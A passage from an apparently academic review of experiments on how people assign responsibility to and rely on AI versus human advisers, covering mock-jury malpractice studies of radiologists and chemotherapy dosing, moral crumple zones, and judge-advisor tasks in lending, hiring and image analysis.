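Leib and colleagues found a much smaller gap between human and AI advisers in their experiment on selfish choices. On a scale from 0 to 100, observers gave 37.8 points of responsibility to a human who had recommended the selfish choice and 35.7 to an AI that had done the same. The decision-maker's share was therefore only 2 points higher with an AI adviser, compared with 7 to 13 points in the bank scenarios.

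The bank scenarios may have produced larger differences because they did not specify who had made the mistake or who had the final say. Participants had to fill in these details, so their answers could depend strongly on what they assumed AI systems are allowed to do. In the experiment on selfish choices, observers knew exactly who had advised what and who had decided. Our radiologist's case is closer to that experiment, since the radiologist makes the final decision. The difference between an AI adviser and a human one may therefore be small when a decision-maker clearly follows advice.

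How an AI is described can also matter. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,261 human resources and finance managers to review documents that contained deliberate errors. The managers read that an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee had produced the documents. These labels made no statistically significant difference across the whole sample. But 23% of the managers worked in organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. In this group, those told that an "AI employee" had produced the documents assigned about 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves, and 8 more to the AI, than those told it was an "AI tool". They also caught fewer errors.

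This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because the subgroup contains only about 290 managers, spread over three labels. Wiles and colleagues also could not assign managers to organisations at random, so something else about these workplaces may explain why the label mattered there. Still, the result raises the possibility that, in the bank scenarios, calling the AI a teammate lowered the employee's share compared with calling it a tool, even though the share was higher than with a human colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues could not test this because they did not include a version with an AI tool.

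### Choosing an adviser who can share the responsibility

If people can share responsibility with a human adviser more easily than with an AI, they have a reason to prefer the human before anything goes wrong. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* tests this idea. Participants imagined sitting on a board of directors facing an investment decision or on a clinical trials committee. They rated how trustworthy and how responsible a human and an algorithmic adviser seemed, and then chose one. Some participants also read a disclaimer that the adviser would take no responsibility for the outcome.

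Participants saw the human adviser as more responsible than the algorithm. The disclaimer changed how responsible the human seemed but had little or no effect on ratings of the algorithm, probably because participants had not expected the algorithm to take much responsibility. The more responsible the human adviser seemed, the more likely participants were to choose that adviser.

This suggests a reason for algorithm aversion unrelated to accuracy. A manager might think an algorithm forecasts better and still prefer a consultant who could be held responsible for a bad forecast. However, the researchers varied only the disclaimer, and people who see human advisers as more responsible may prefer them for other reasons too. Participants also rated responsibility just before choosing, which may have made it seem more important than it would in an ordinary decision.

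In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine losing out over airline tickets, a winter jacket and an investment. Some imagined having followed wrong advice, and others imagined having rejected advice that would have helped. The researchers measured regret, which concerns one's own choice, and disappointment, which concerns outside circumstances. When people had followed wrong advice, neither feeling differed significantly between an AI adviser and a human expert. More regret might have been expected with the AI if people cannot share responsibility with it.

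That result is weak evidence either way. The two items for each feeling were poorly consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha between .26 and .51), and the researchers excluded 154 of the 366 people they recruited. Paying too much for a jacket is also a minor harm that affects only the decision-maker, so people have less reason to look for someone else to share the responsibility.

### The moral crumple zone

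In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the person closest to it can take the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened. This person protects the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The people who designed and managed the system attract less attention.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and misleading readings led the operators to believe there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps and made the accident worse. Plant managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters, and maintenance workers had followed instructions to cut corners on valve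 tests. Yet two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

The bank studies fit this idea in one respect, because participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the other team member was an AI. But in a moral crumple zone, the human also has little control, and the vignettes did not describe how much control the employee had. Participants may have assumed that the employee could overrule the AI, in which case a larger share of responsibility would be fair. The slider also let participants divide responsibility only between the two team members. They could not assign any to the bank's managers or the developer, so the studies cannot show whether blaming the employee protected anyone else. The employee's average share was between 48 and 65 points, far from all of the blame.

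In experiments by Arnestad and colleagues, having the option to take control increased a person's blame even when that person lacked the time or ability to use it. The researchers tested two possible reasons: the person seems to have done more to cause the harm, and observers can more easily imagine how the person might have prevented it. People also preferred machines with a manual mode, even when the automatic mode worked better and the manual mode cost extra. They may therefore choose an option that exposes them to more blame without giving them useful control.

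In the triage and legal scenarios, observers did hold people less responsible when the text described them as having little control. Observers seem to take obvious limits on control into account but give too much weight to an option that exists only in theory. A radiologist can always reject an AI's reading, but if they have 30 seconds for each scan, they may be unable to use that option properly. A jury that hears only that the radiologist had the final say could easily overlook this.

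## Mock-jury studies of doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Juries decide who was at fault and whether the patient receives compensation, but researchers can rarely observe them deciding cases about AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, note that only a fraction of malpractice suits reach a jury and many more settle. Settlements mostly stay out of the public record and trials take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers therefore run mock-jury studies, in which participants read about a lawsuit and judge it as jurors would. The results also matter for cases that settle, because both sides negotiate based on the likely verdict.

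The threat of a lawsuit can also change how doctors work. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability for Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, expect doctors to rely on AI more readily if the law protects them for doing so. If doctors risk liability whenever they depart from standard practice, they may reject surprising advice even when it is right. For radiologists, the main legal risk is a missed or mistaken finding. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that diagnostic errors feature in 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology, compared with 27.6% in other specialties.

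To find a doctor negligent, a US jury must decide that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the patient's injury. In mock-jury studies, the duty and the injury are usually given, and participants judge whether there was a breach. The test is whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have, which courts have traditionally judged by the customs of the profession.

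### A chemotherapy dose

Legal scholars had expected the law's emphasis on customary practice to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Price and colleagues called tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm, "inherently conservative", HealthExec reports. On this view, a doctor is legally safer rejecting non-standard advice.

Tobia and colleagues ran the first experiment on this question, using a scenario that Price and colleagues had devised. A hospital's AI system advises a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer to give either the standard drug dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in all four versions. The researchers analysed answers from 1,356 of the 2,060 US adults who completed the study in March 2020. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable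 doctor could have made the decision, so higher ratings mean a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the independent experts whom German courts appoint and whose opinions often decide a case.

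| AI's advice and doctor's response | Treatment given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard, accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

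(The paper prints 60.07 for physicians judging accepted non-standard advice, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

In the 2020 ratings, participants did not penalise doctors for following non-standard advice because they gave more credit for following the AI than for giving standard treatment. Following the AI added 1.22 points, whether the treatment given was standard (5.77 − 4.55) or not (5.09 − 3.87). Standard treatment added 0.68 points whether or not the doctor followed the AI, so the legal scholars were right that it counts in a doctor's favour. But a doctor who rejected non-standard advice to give standard treatment also lost 1.22 points for overruling the AI, and so ended up 0.54 points worse off.

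In 2023, the US pattern was the same but much weaker. Following the AI added only 0.42 points to the ratings and giving standard treatment added 0.29. Ratings for accepting and rejecting non-standard advice no longer differed significantly. The two experiments worded the question differently, so the weaker effects don't necessarily mean that attitudes to AI had changed.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that German physicians also consider both whether the doctor followed the AI and whether the treatment was standard. However, the interaction that would show an effect of standard treatment was not significant among physicians (p = .23). Their ratings fit about equally well with the simpler explanation that they considered only whether the doctor followed the AI.

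In the 2020 experiment, exclusions also left the groups unequal in size, with 401 participants judging accepted standard advice and 284 judging rejected non-standard advice. If the groups began equal, the researchers excluded about 22% of one and 45% of the other, which could have introduced differences besides the text participants read. The results held when the researchers included everyone, so this probably doesn't explain the pattern. A more important limitation is that every doctor in these experiments had an AI, so the experiments cannot show whether following the AI protects the doctor or overruling it harms the doctor.

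### When the AI sees what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues made that comparison in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two lawsuits that participants judged. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

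The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either learned an error rate for the AI or did not.

In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided against the radiologist when there was no AI. Half did so when the AI had also missed the bleed, but with fewer than 270 people in each condition, chance could explain that difference. The AI's matching error therefore gave the radiologist little or no protection. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly three-quarters sided against the radiologist, an increase Bernstein calls an "AI penalty". This suggests that the chemotherapy ratings also reflect a penalty for overruling the AI more than a reward for following it.

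A radiologist who missed a tumour after an AI had flagged it would probably face a more hostile jury than one who agreed with an AI that rated the same tumour as harmless, even though both made the same error.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

Bernstein suspects that people tend to assume AI is always right. If so, telling jurors about the AI's mistakes should help a radiologist who overruled it. The experiment used two error rates, the false discovery rate (the share of the AI's alarms that are false) and the false omission rate (the share of its all-clears that are wrong).

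Suppose an AI reads 1,000 brain scans, of which 100 show bleeding. It correctly classifies 90% of the scans with bleeding and 90% of those without.

| AI's result | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| All-clear | 10 | 810 | 820 |

The false discovery rate is 90/180, or 50%, and the false omission rate is 10/820, or about 1.2%. A juror told only that the AI was "90% accurate" would probably not guess that half its alarms were false. The rates also depend on how common bleeding is. If only 20 of the 1,000 scans showed bleeding, the same AI would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, a false discovery rate of 84%.

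The false discovery rate matters when a radiologist has dismissed an alarm, because doing so looks less careless if many alarms are false. The false omission rate matters when the AI and the radiologist have both missed something. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants the false omission rate reduced the share siding against the radiologist from half to a third. Bernstein reports that once participants knew the AI made mistakes, they also became more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it.

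There are two possible reasons why the false omission rate helped the radiologist. A low rate suggests that the radiologist had good grounds to trust the AI's all-clear. But any rate above zero also shows that the AI misses some bleeds, which may make this one seem hard to see. Researchers could test these explanations by varying the rate, since a higher rate would weaken the first and strengthen the second. A real jury would also want to know whether this bleed was faint or obvious, which neither error rate shows.

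### Reading the scan twice

Hospitals may also be able to reduce the penalty by changing when radiologists see the AI's output. Bernstein and colleagues tested this with 282 participants in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, 2026), again using the brain-bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a stroke drug that can worsen a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

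In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag visible. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the flag. After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double reading brought the share close to the level without AI in the earlier experiment, although that comparison is between separate samples.

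AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. Deference is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Participants may instead have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had taken more care, or that a bleed missed twice must have been hard to see.

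The two versions differed in the number of readings and in whether the first was done without AI, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. A third version, with two readings that both included the AI's flag, would help separate the two effects. In the eye-clinic scenarios, the order of the doctor's and the AI's assessments affected patients' trust. Double reading would take more of the radiologist's time, and the experiment did not test whether it reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

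### What a real trial would add

Participants in these experiments read a short text and answered alone. A real jury hears experts for both sides, watches lawyers cross-examine them, receives instructions from a judge and deliberates. Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors might generally defer to the expert who favours using AI, but their experiment had no experts. Disclosing an error rate imitates one piece of expert evidence but omits the other side's response. In a trial, the patient's lawyer could respond that even an alarm with a 50% chance of being right deserves a very careful second look.

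Deliberation could make the differences between versions larger. If 12-person juries were drawn at random from people like those in the double-reading experiment, a majority would side against the radiologist before any discussion in about 94% of juries after a single reading and 47% after a double reading. If the initial majority always won, a 22-point difference between individuals would become a 47-point difference between juries. Discussion might also change jurors' minds, so the percentages in these studies are not estimates of how often radiologists would lose.

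Legal instructions can also change how people assign fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports a mock-jury experiment in which 199 US participants divided fault for harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. None of the cases involved a doctor. At first, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. Participants divided the fault again after the researchers explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault.

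In 71 of the 97 decisions where participants had blamed the AI, they moved some of its share to the user or the victim instead of giving all of it to the company that deployed the AI. One participant had assigned 40% of the fault to the company, 35% to the user, 10% to the victim and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the participant assigned 30% to the company, 45% to the user and 25% to the victim. Part of this shift is arithmetic, since everyone's share grows if the remaining fault is scaled up to 100%. After allowing for this, the user or the victim still gained extra blame in 26 of 95 decisions. In the malpractice experiments, participants judged only the doctor, so these studies cannot show how much fault a jury would assign to the hospital or the developer.

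### Judging with hindsight

Mock jurors also know from the start that the patient had a bleed and that the AI found it. This may lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote about malpractice in radiology, as saying that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. The AI's correct alarm may have a similar effect in the experiments.

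In the worked example, a radiologist using the AI sees 180 alarms, half of them false. The jury hears about only one alarm, which was correct, and not about the false ones that the radiologist rightly dismissed. Disclosing the false discovery rate may help because it reminds jurors of those cases.

The same selection affects the chemotherapy experiment. Because the patient always came to harm, Tobia and colleagues treat the AI's advice as wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when the doctor rejected it. The 1.22 points therefore show how participants judged following bad advice compared with overruling good advice. A doctor who overrules bad advice will usually harm nobody and not be sued.

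Like real malpractice cases, the experiments begin with an injury, so they measure only the risk of liability once harm has occurred. A doctor's total legal risk also depends on how likely the harm is. A doctor with strong reasons to think the AI is wrong may reduce the total risk by rejecting its advice, even though jurors would be harsher if the doctor turned out to be mistaken.

### Would doctors defer to the AI?

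Grayson Baird, one of the researchers in the radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because an error would count against them. Deferring to the AI for this reason is a form of defensive medicine, in which doctors change care to protect themselves from lawsuits. Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up tests. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of the AI's findings on the images. Such records would make it easy to prove that a radiologist had dismissed an alarm.

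The incentive applies mainly to alarms. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm risks the AI penalty, but one who accepts a false alarm will often just order another test. Accepting a false alarm can still do harm, for example if a doctor withholds t-PA from a stroke patient because of a bleed that isn't there. None of the radiology experiments tested how jurors would judge that error. The results also give a radiologist who sees something suspicious no reason to accept the AI's all-clear.

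Doctors may also respond by avoiding AI. Dai and Singh (2021), in *AI on Call*, modelled how liability affects a doctor's decision to consult an AI system. The model predicts that doctors will overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them and avoid it when they are uncertain (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Liability Concerns*, 2023). Consulting the AI in an uncertain case creates a legal risk if the doctor then doesn't follow its advice. Doctors would therefore go without AI in the cases where a second opinion could help most, although they cannot avoid it if the hospital runs it on every scan.

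Interviews suggest that some doctors would reject AI advice rather than defer to it. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed 10 physicians about a mock-up of an AI system that recommends drug doses. Most said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because of the possible liability. All ten also worried that doctors would rely on it without thinking, which could itself be negligent. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are. If the mock-jury results are right, disregarding the AI is often the legally riskier choice when a patient is harmed.

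Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law a doctor is not automatically negligent for declining to follow an AI that outperforms the average doctor. In Berz's account, negligence depends on what a doctor could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances. However, earlier research reviewed by Mansi and Riedl found that doctors often misjudge their legal risk and that changes in the law do little to correct these misjudgments. Mock-jury findings may therefore influence doctors mainly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers, as Tacconelli and colleagues suggest.

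## Simulated tasks: when people follow AI advice

Most of the physicians Mansi and Riedl interviewed said they would disregard an AI that disagreed with them, but an interview can't show whether they would. Simulated decision tasks let researchers compare how much people say they trust an adviser with how often they follow its advice.

### One trial, step by step

Many of these tasks use a design called the judge-advisor system, in which the participant is the judge and makes the final decision. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a version with all the usual steps:

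1. The participant reads a question, for example about physics or probability, with two possible answers.
2. They choose an answer and rate their confidence in it from 0% to 100%.
3. They discuss the question by text message with an AI, which the researchers have told to argue for a particular answer.
4. They answer again and give a new confidence rating.
5. They learn which answer was correct, and so whether the AI was right.
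6. After five such conversations, they rate how persuasive, likeable and reliable the adviser was.

Participants completed the first two steps for 30 questions before they received any advice, and the researchers then picked five questions for the conversations.

Suppose a participant is 40% confident in answer A, the AI argues for B, and the participant ends up 70% confident in B. On a scale from −100 (certain of A) to 100 (certain of B), they have moved from −40 to 70. Jones and colleagues halve this 110-point change to get a score of 55. They also record whether the participant adopted the AI's answer. Someone who is unsure might switch even without advice, so the researchers compare the result with a chance rate of (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence as a fraction. At 20% confidence, the chance rate is 40%.

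Few experiments include every step. Some use a concurrent protocol, with no first judgement. Others give no feedback, so participants can judge the adviser only by their own knowledge. Participants may also skim the advice, so an experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) required them to pick out the features the AI had highlighted.

### Loans, X-rays and a simulated chemical plant

Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, in *Imperfect Automation Schema*, describe a pattern in which people trust AI less than a human expert throughout, and a mistake damages trust in both to a similar extent. This differs from an older theory, which holds that people expect machines to work perfectly. Under that theory, people would trust a machine more than a person at first, but lose that trust faster when it makes a mistake.

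Three preregistered experiments at the Technische Universität Berlin found this pattern. They date from November 2020 to April 2021, before AI chatbots were widely used. Each participant made ten decisions with one adviser. The instructions described the adviser as an AI based on neural networks, an established decision support system with fixed rules, or an experienced colleague. In the loan task, participants decided how much to lend to fictional applicants. In the X-ray task, they estimated how much of a simulated scan was suspiciously bright. In the chemical plant task, they estimated how much of a container's contents was reactive.

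Half of the participants received only correct advice. The other half received one obviously wrong recommendation on the seventh decision, such as a full loan for someone with no job and large debts. Participants saw each case for five seconds before the recommendation appeared but did not record an initial judgement. The final samples were 281, 268 and 274 people.

| Task | Adviser | Trust (0–100) | Adviser took responsibility (1–7) | Willing to be judged by it alone (1–7) |
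|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Colleague | 84.7 | 5.08 | 2.79 |
| Loans | AI | 76.4 | 3.66 | 3.68 |
| Loans | Decision support system | 78.3 | 3.40 | 3.93 |
| X-rays | Colleague | 82.6 | 5.07 | 2.19 |
| X-rays | AI | 65.7 | 2.68 | 2.35 |
| X-rays | Decision support system | 69.6 | 2.99 | 3.10 |
| Chemical plant | Colleague | 78.8 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Chemical plant | AI | 66.8 | 2.81 | 3.30 |
| Chemical plant | Decision support system | 67.1 | 2.80 | 3.03 |

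Participants trusted the colleague most in all three tasks and trusted the two machines about equally. They were also more inclined to agree that the colleague took responsibility for their actions. In the driving scenarios of Longin and colleagues, observers assigned responsibility to an AI assistant but not to an ordinary warning system. In the Berlin experiment, participants rated the AI no higher on responsibility than software with fixed rules. However, they were rating whether the adviser took responsibility, which is different from whether it deserved any.

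The wrong recommendation reduced trust significantly in the X-ray and chemical plant tasks, and narrowly missed significance in the loan task (77.7 against 81.5, p = .053). It did not reduce trust in the machines more than trust in the colleague. Participants in the loan task also departed further from the recommended amount, by 3,905 on average if one recommendation was wrong and by 2,601 if none was. These averages seem to include the wrong recommendation itself, which any attentive participant would reject, so they don't show how much the mistake reduced reliance on the correct advice that followed.

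In the loan task, participants trusted the colleague about 8 points more than the AI, but the type of adviser made no significant difference to how closely they followed the recommendations.

The researchers also excluded everyone who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell inattention from excessive trust. This removed 19, 32 and 26 people, or 13%, 21% and 17% of those who had received the wrong recommendation. The published results may therefore leave out the participants who relied on their adviser most.

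When participants imagined being assessed themselves, their preference reversed, and they were more willing to let either machine decide on their loan than to let the colleague decide. In the X-ray task, only the older system had a significant advantage over the colleague. These results conflict with the patient vignettes, in which AI alone came last, possibly because the Berlin task reduced an X-ray to a measurement of brightness and participants may have pictured a calculation more than a consultation.

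In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) later repeated the comparison with a simulated X-ray task and added a human novice. Participants trusted the human expert most, then the AI, then the novice. The result of comparing AI with "a human" can therefore depend on whether participants imagine an expert or a novice. Trust and reliance fell after a failure and recovered once the advice was correct again, and participants forgave all three advisers about equally.

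### Ethical decisions with an AI or a human expert

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) studied decisions on which reasonable people disagree, whereas the recommendations in the Berlin tasks were clearly right or wrong. The adviser was again simulated and dated from before the spread of chatbots. The 428 participants played drone operators in a simulation. Some delivered gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, and others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone on its way to a football stadium. Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and had 30 seconds per decision.

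In one decision, the operator could choose an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87, or a 48% chance of saving 92. The first option saves only 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the others. Neither expert ever gave clearly bad advice. Each recommended the option most likely to succeed half of the time and the option with the best average outcome the other half.

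Participants considered the AI more capable than the human expert (5.66 against 5.15, d = 0.52) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 against 5.00, d = 0.30). Many thought moral trust did not apply to an AI. On average, about 121 marked any given moral item, such as "sincere", as not fitting the AI, compared with 45 for the human expert. The moral trust score excludes these answers, so it may overstate how far participants trusted the AI morally.

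The table shows how often participants chose something other than the expert's recommendation. It combines people who received advice with people who could veto the expert's decision, because this difference had no significant effect.

| Decision | Departed from human expert | Departed from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 49% | 55% |
| 3 | 46% | 39% |
| 4 | 43% | 38% |

Tolmeijer and colleagues report that participants accepted the AI's recommendations more often than the human expert's, but this was true only in the last two of the four decisions. Overall, participants did not follow the human expert 47% of the time and the AI 46% of the time. The significance tests are also puzzling, because the 6-point gap in the second decision has p = .454 while the 5-point gap in the fourth has p < .001. It seems safest to conclude that people followed the AI about as often as the human expert,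 although they had less moral trust in it.

Participants also rated each party's moral responsibility for the collateral damage from 1 to 7. They rated the human expert 4.39 and the AI 2.64, a large difference (d = 1.0). They rated the AI's programmer 3.69 and its seller 3.81. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that part of the responsibility shifts to the people who make and sell the AI. However, they asked about programmers and sellers only in the AI version, and did not ask about the people who had trained or employed the human expert, whom participants might also have held responsible. Participants rated their own responsibility the same whether the expert was human or AI, perhaps because the training had told them that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome.

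Later work on chatbots also suggests that trust in an AI's competence affects people's decisions more than other kinds of trust do. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how warm an AI was and how far it tailored its messages to the user. Depending on the version, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to the AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and the relationship was weak (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = .04).

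### Hiring with a faulty score

Advice can also be wrong repeatedly in less obvious ways. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested whether people notice such advice and whether explanations help. The Saarland University study appeared in 2026 but uses data from 2022. The 218 participants rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. About 40% of them had some experience selecting applicants.

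For each applicant, participants saw a CV and a score from a simulated AI, from 0% to 100% suitable. The scores were accurate for three applicants and much too low for the other three. Participants saw the accurate and inaccurate scores in separate blocks, in random order. Half of the participants also received an explanation of each score.

To decide how suitable each applicant was, the researchers had asked six graduate students of organisational psychology to rate twelve applications. The researchers kept six applications that had ratings near the average and on which the students largely agreed. One applicant was rated 50% suitable, four 60% and one 70%. The experiment treated these average opinions as correct, but nobody knows how well the applicants would have done the job. After a second pilot study with 16 people, the researchers made the inaccurate scores 40% too low. They apparently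 meant percentage points, so an applicant rated 60% suitable would receive a score of 20%.

The measure of reliance was the distance between the participant's rating and the AI's score:

distance from the advice = |AI's score − participant's rating|

If a participant gives the applicant who scored 20% a suitability rating of 45%, the rating is 25 points from the advice and 15 points from the truth. When the score is accurate, the two distances are equal.

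| Measure | Accurate scores | Inaccurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score was unexpected (1–5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence of the AI (1–5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Distance from the advice (points) | 14.65 | 26.94 |

Participants evidently noticed that something was wrong. They found the inaccurate scores more surprising, trusted the AI less and moved further from its advice. In a mediation analysis, surprise accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust, but for only 5.3 points of the 12.3-point increase in distance from the advice.

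The distances would differ even if everyone ignored the AI, because a participant who always gave the true rating would be 0 points from the accurate scores and 40 points from the inaccurate ones. The average distance of 27 points from the inaccurate scores therefore suggests that those scores pulled ratings down. If participants always adjusted upwards, their ratings were still about 13 points too low on average. Hunsicker and colleagues suspect anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. Participants also departed from the accurate scores by about 15 points, so they would have been more accurate by the students' standard if they had copied those scores.

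The CV and the score were on the same page, so there was no first judgement from which to calculate the weight of advice.

### Why an explanation can make wrong advice weigh more

The explanation was a bar chart showing how five features had affected the score: work experience, type of education, final grade, and skills in Microsoft Office and English. For the inaccurate scores, the researchers made the bars too negative as well. One chart showed the final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the applicant's CV listed an above-average grade. The researchers expected participants to notice such contradictions and reject the score.

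When the scores were inaccurate, participants given an explanation stayed closer to them than participants given none (p = .003, equivalent to d ≈ 0.35). When the scores were accurate, the explanation made little difference. The paper reports p < .001 for the interaction between explanation and score accuracy, but the published test statistic corresponds to about p = .007. The analysis was exploratory, although the researchers had noted beforehand that explanations might persuade people without helping them understand.

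The explanations barely changed how much participants trusted the AI, how competent they thought it was or how surprising they found its scores. But they did strengthen participants' feeling that they understood how the AI worked, from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that this feeling may be enough to make people follow a score more closely, even if they have not understood it. People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy.

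The chart may also have directed attention to the applicant's supposed weaknesses. A participant who doubts a score of 20% might look for reasons to raise it, but the chart shows reasons to keep it low. To check those reasons, the participant has to compare five bars with the CV, which takes more effort than accepting them.

Other kinds of explanation might work differently, and the errors here were unusually large and always in the same direction. Recruiting experience did not change the main results. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on tutoring decisions and found that experience gave only modest protection. When the AI gave a wrong label and no explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay participants 76%. When it gave written reasoning instead, the two groups no longer differed significantly. These error rates include mistakes that people would have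 made without the AI.

### Judging the advice before delegating

People might examine advice more critically if they had to take a position on it. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) asked 192 online workers and military graduate students to act as image analysts. Participants saw 21 pictures with annotations from a simulated AI. One group had to agree or disagree with each annotation, while the other only had to acknowledge it. Everyone then had between 5 and 35 seconds to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI in future.

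Both groups saw the annotation before making any judgment, so the experiment did not test the effect of forming an independent opinion first, as readers do in the double reading of a brain scan. Humr and Canan nevertheless suggest that people should decide before seeing an AI's advice.

Humr and Canan counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate. Averaged over the seven time limits, participants who had agreed or disagreed delegated 56% of the time, compared with 53% for those who had not. Humr and Canan interpret this as a boost to trust and model it with quantum probability, a mathematical framework from physics in which asking a question can change the state of the system. Ordinary probability requires that

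P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate if agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate if disagree)

If people form the same opinions when nobody asks, and act on them in the same way, the share who delegate should not depend on whether they are asked. With five seconds to decide, that share was 0.710 × 0.597 + 0.290 × 0.139 = 0.464 in the group that gave an opinion and 0.412 in the group that was not asked for one.

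The figures come from different people, however, and the paper reports no test of whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. With fewer than 200 participants, a gap of 5 points at one time limit, or 3 points overall, would not be surprising by chance alone. This evidence is not enough to justify abandoning ordinary probability.

Participants agreed with the AI about 76% of the time, although its annotations were right only 48% of the time. The pictures were ambiguous, and participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy. Participants who agreed with the AI were not always willing to delegate to it, since about a third of the ratings after an agreement fell below 75.

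### When stated trust and behaviour part ways

Participants' not knowing how accurate the AI was cannot explain the most striking result in Jones and colleagues' experiments. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the language model GPT-4.5 argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the AI always argued against the participant's answer.

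Participants adopted the AI's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half of the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Yet participants whose AI had always been wrong rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. The task had two possible answers, so participants whose AI had been wrong all four times had reason to choose the opposite of its recommendation.

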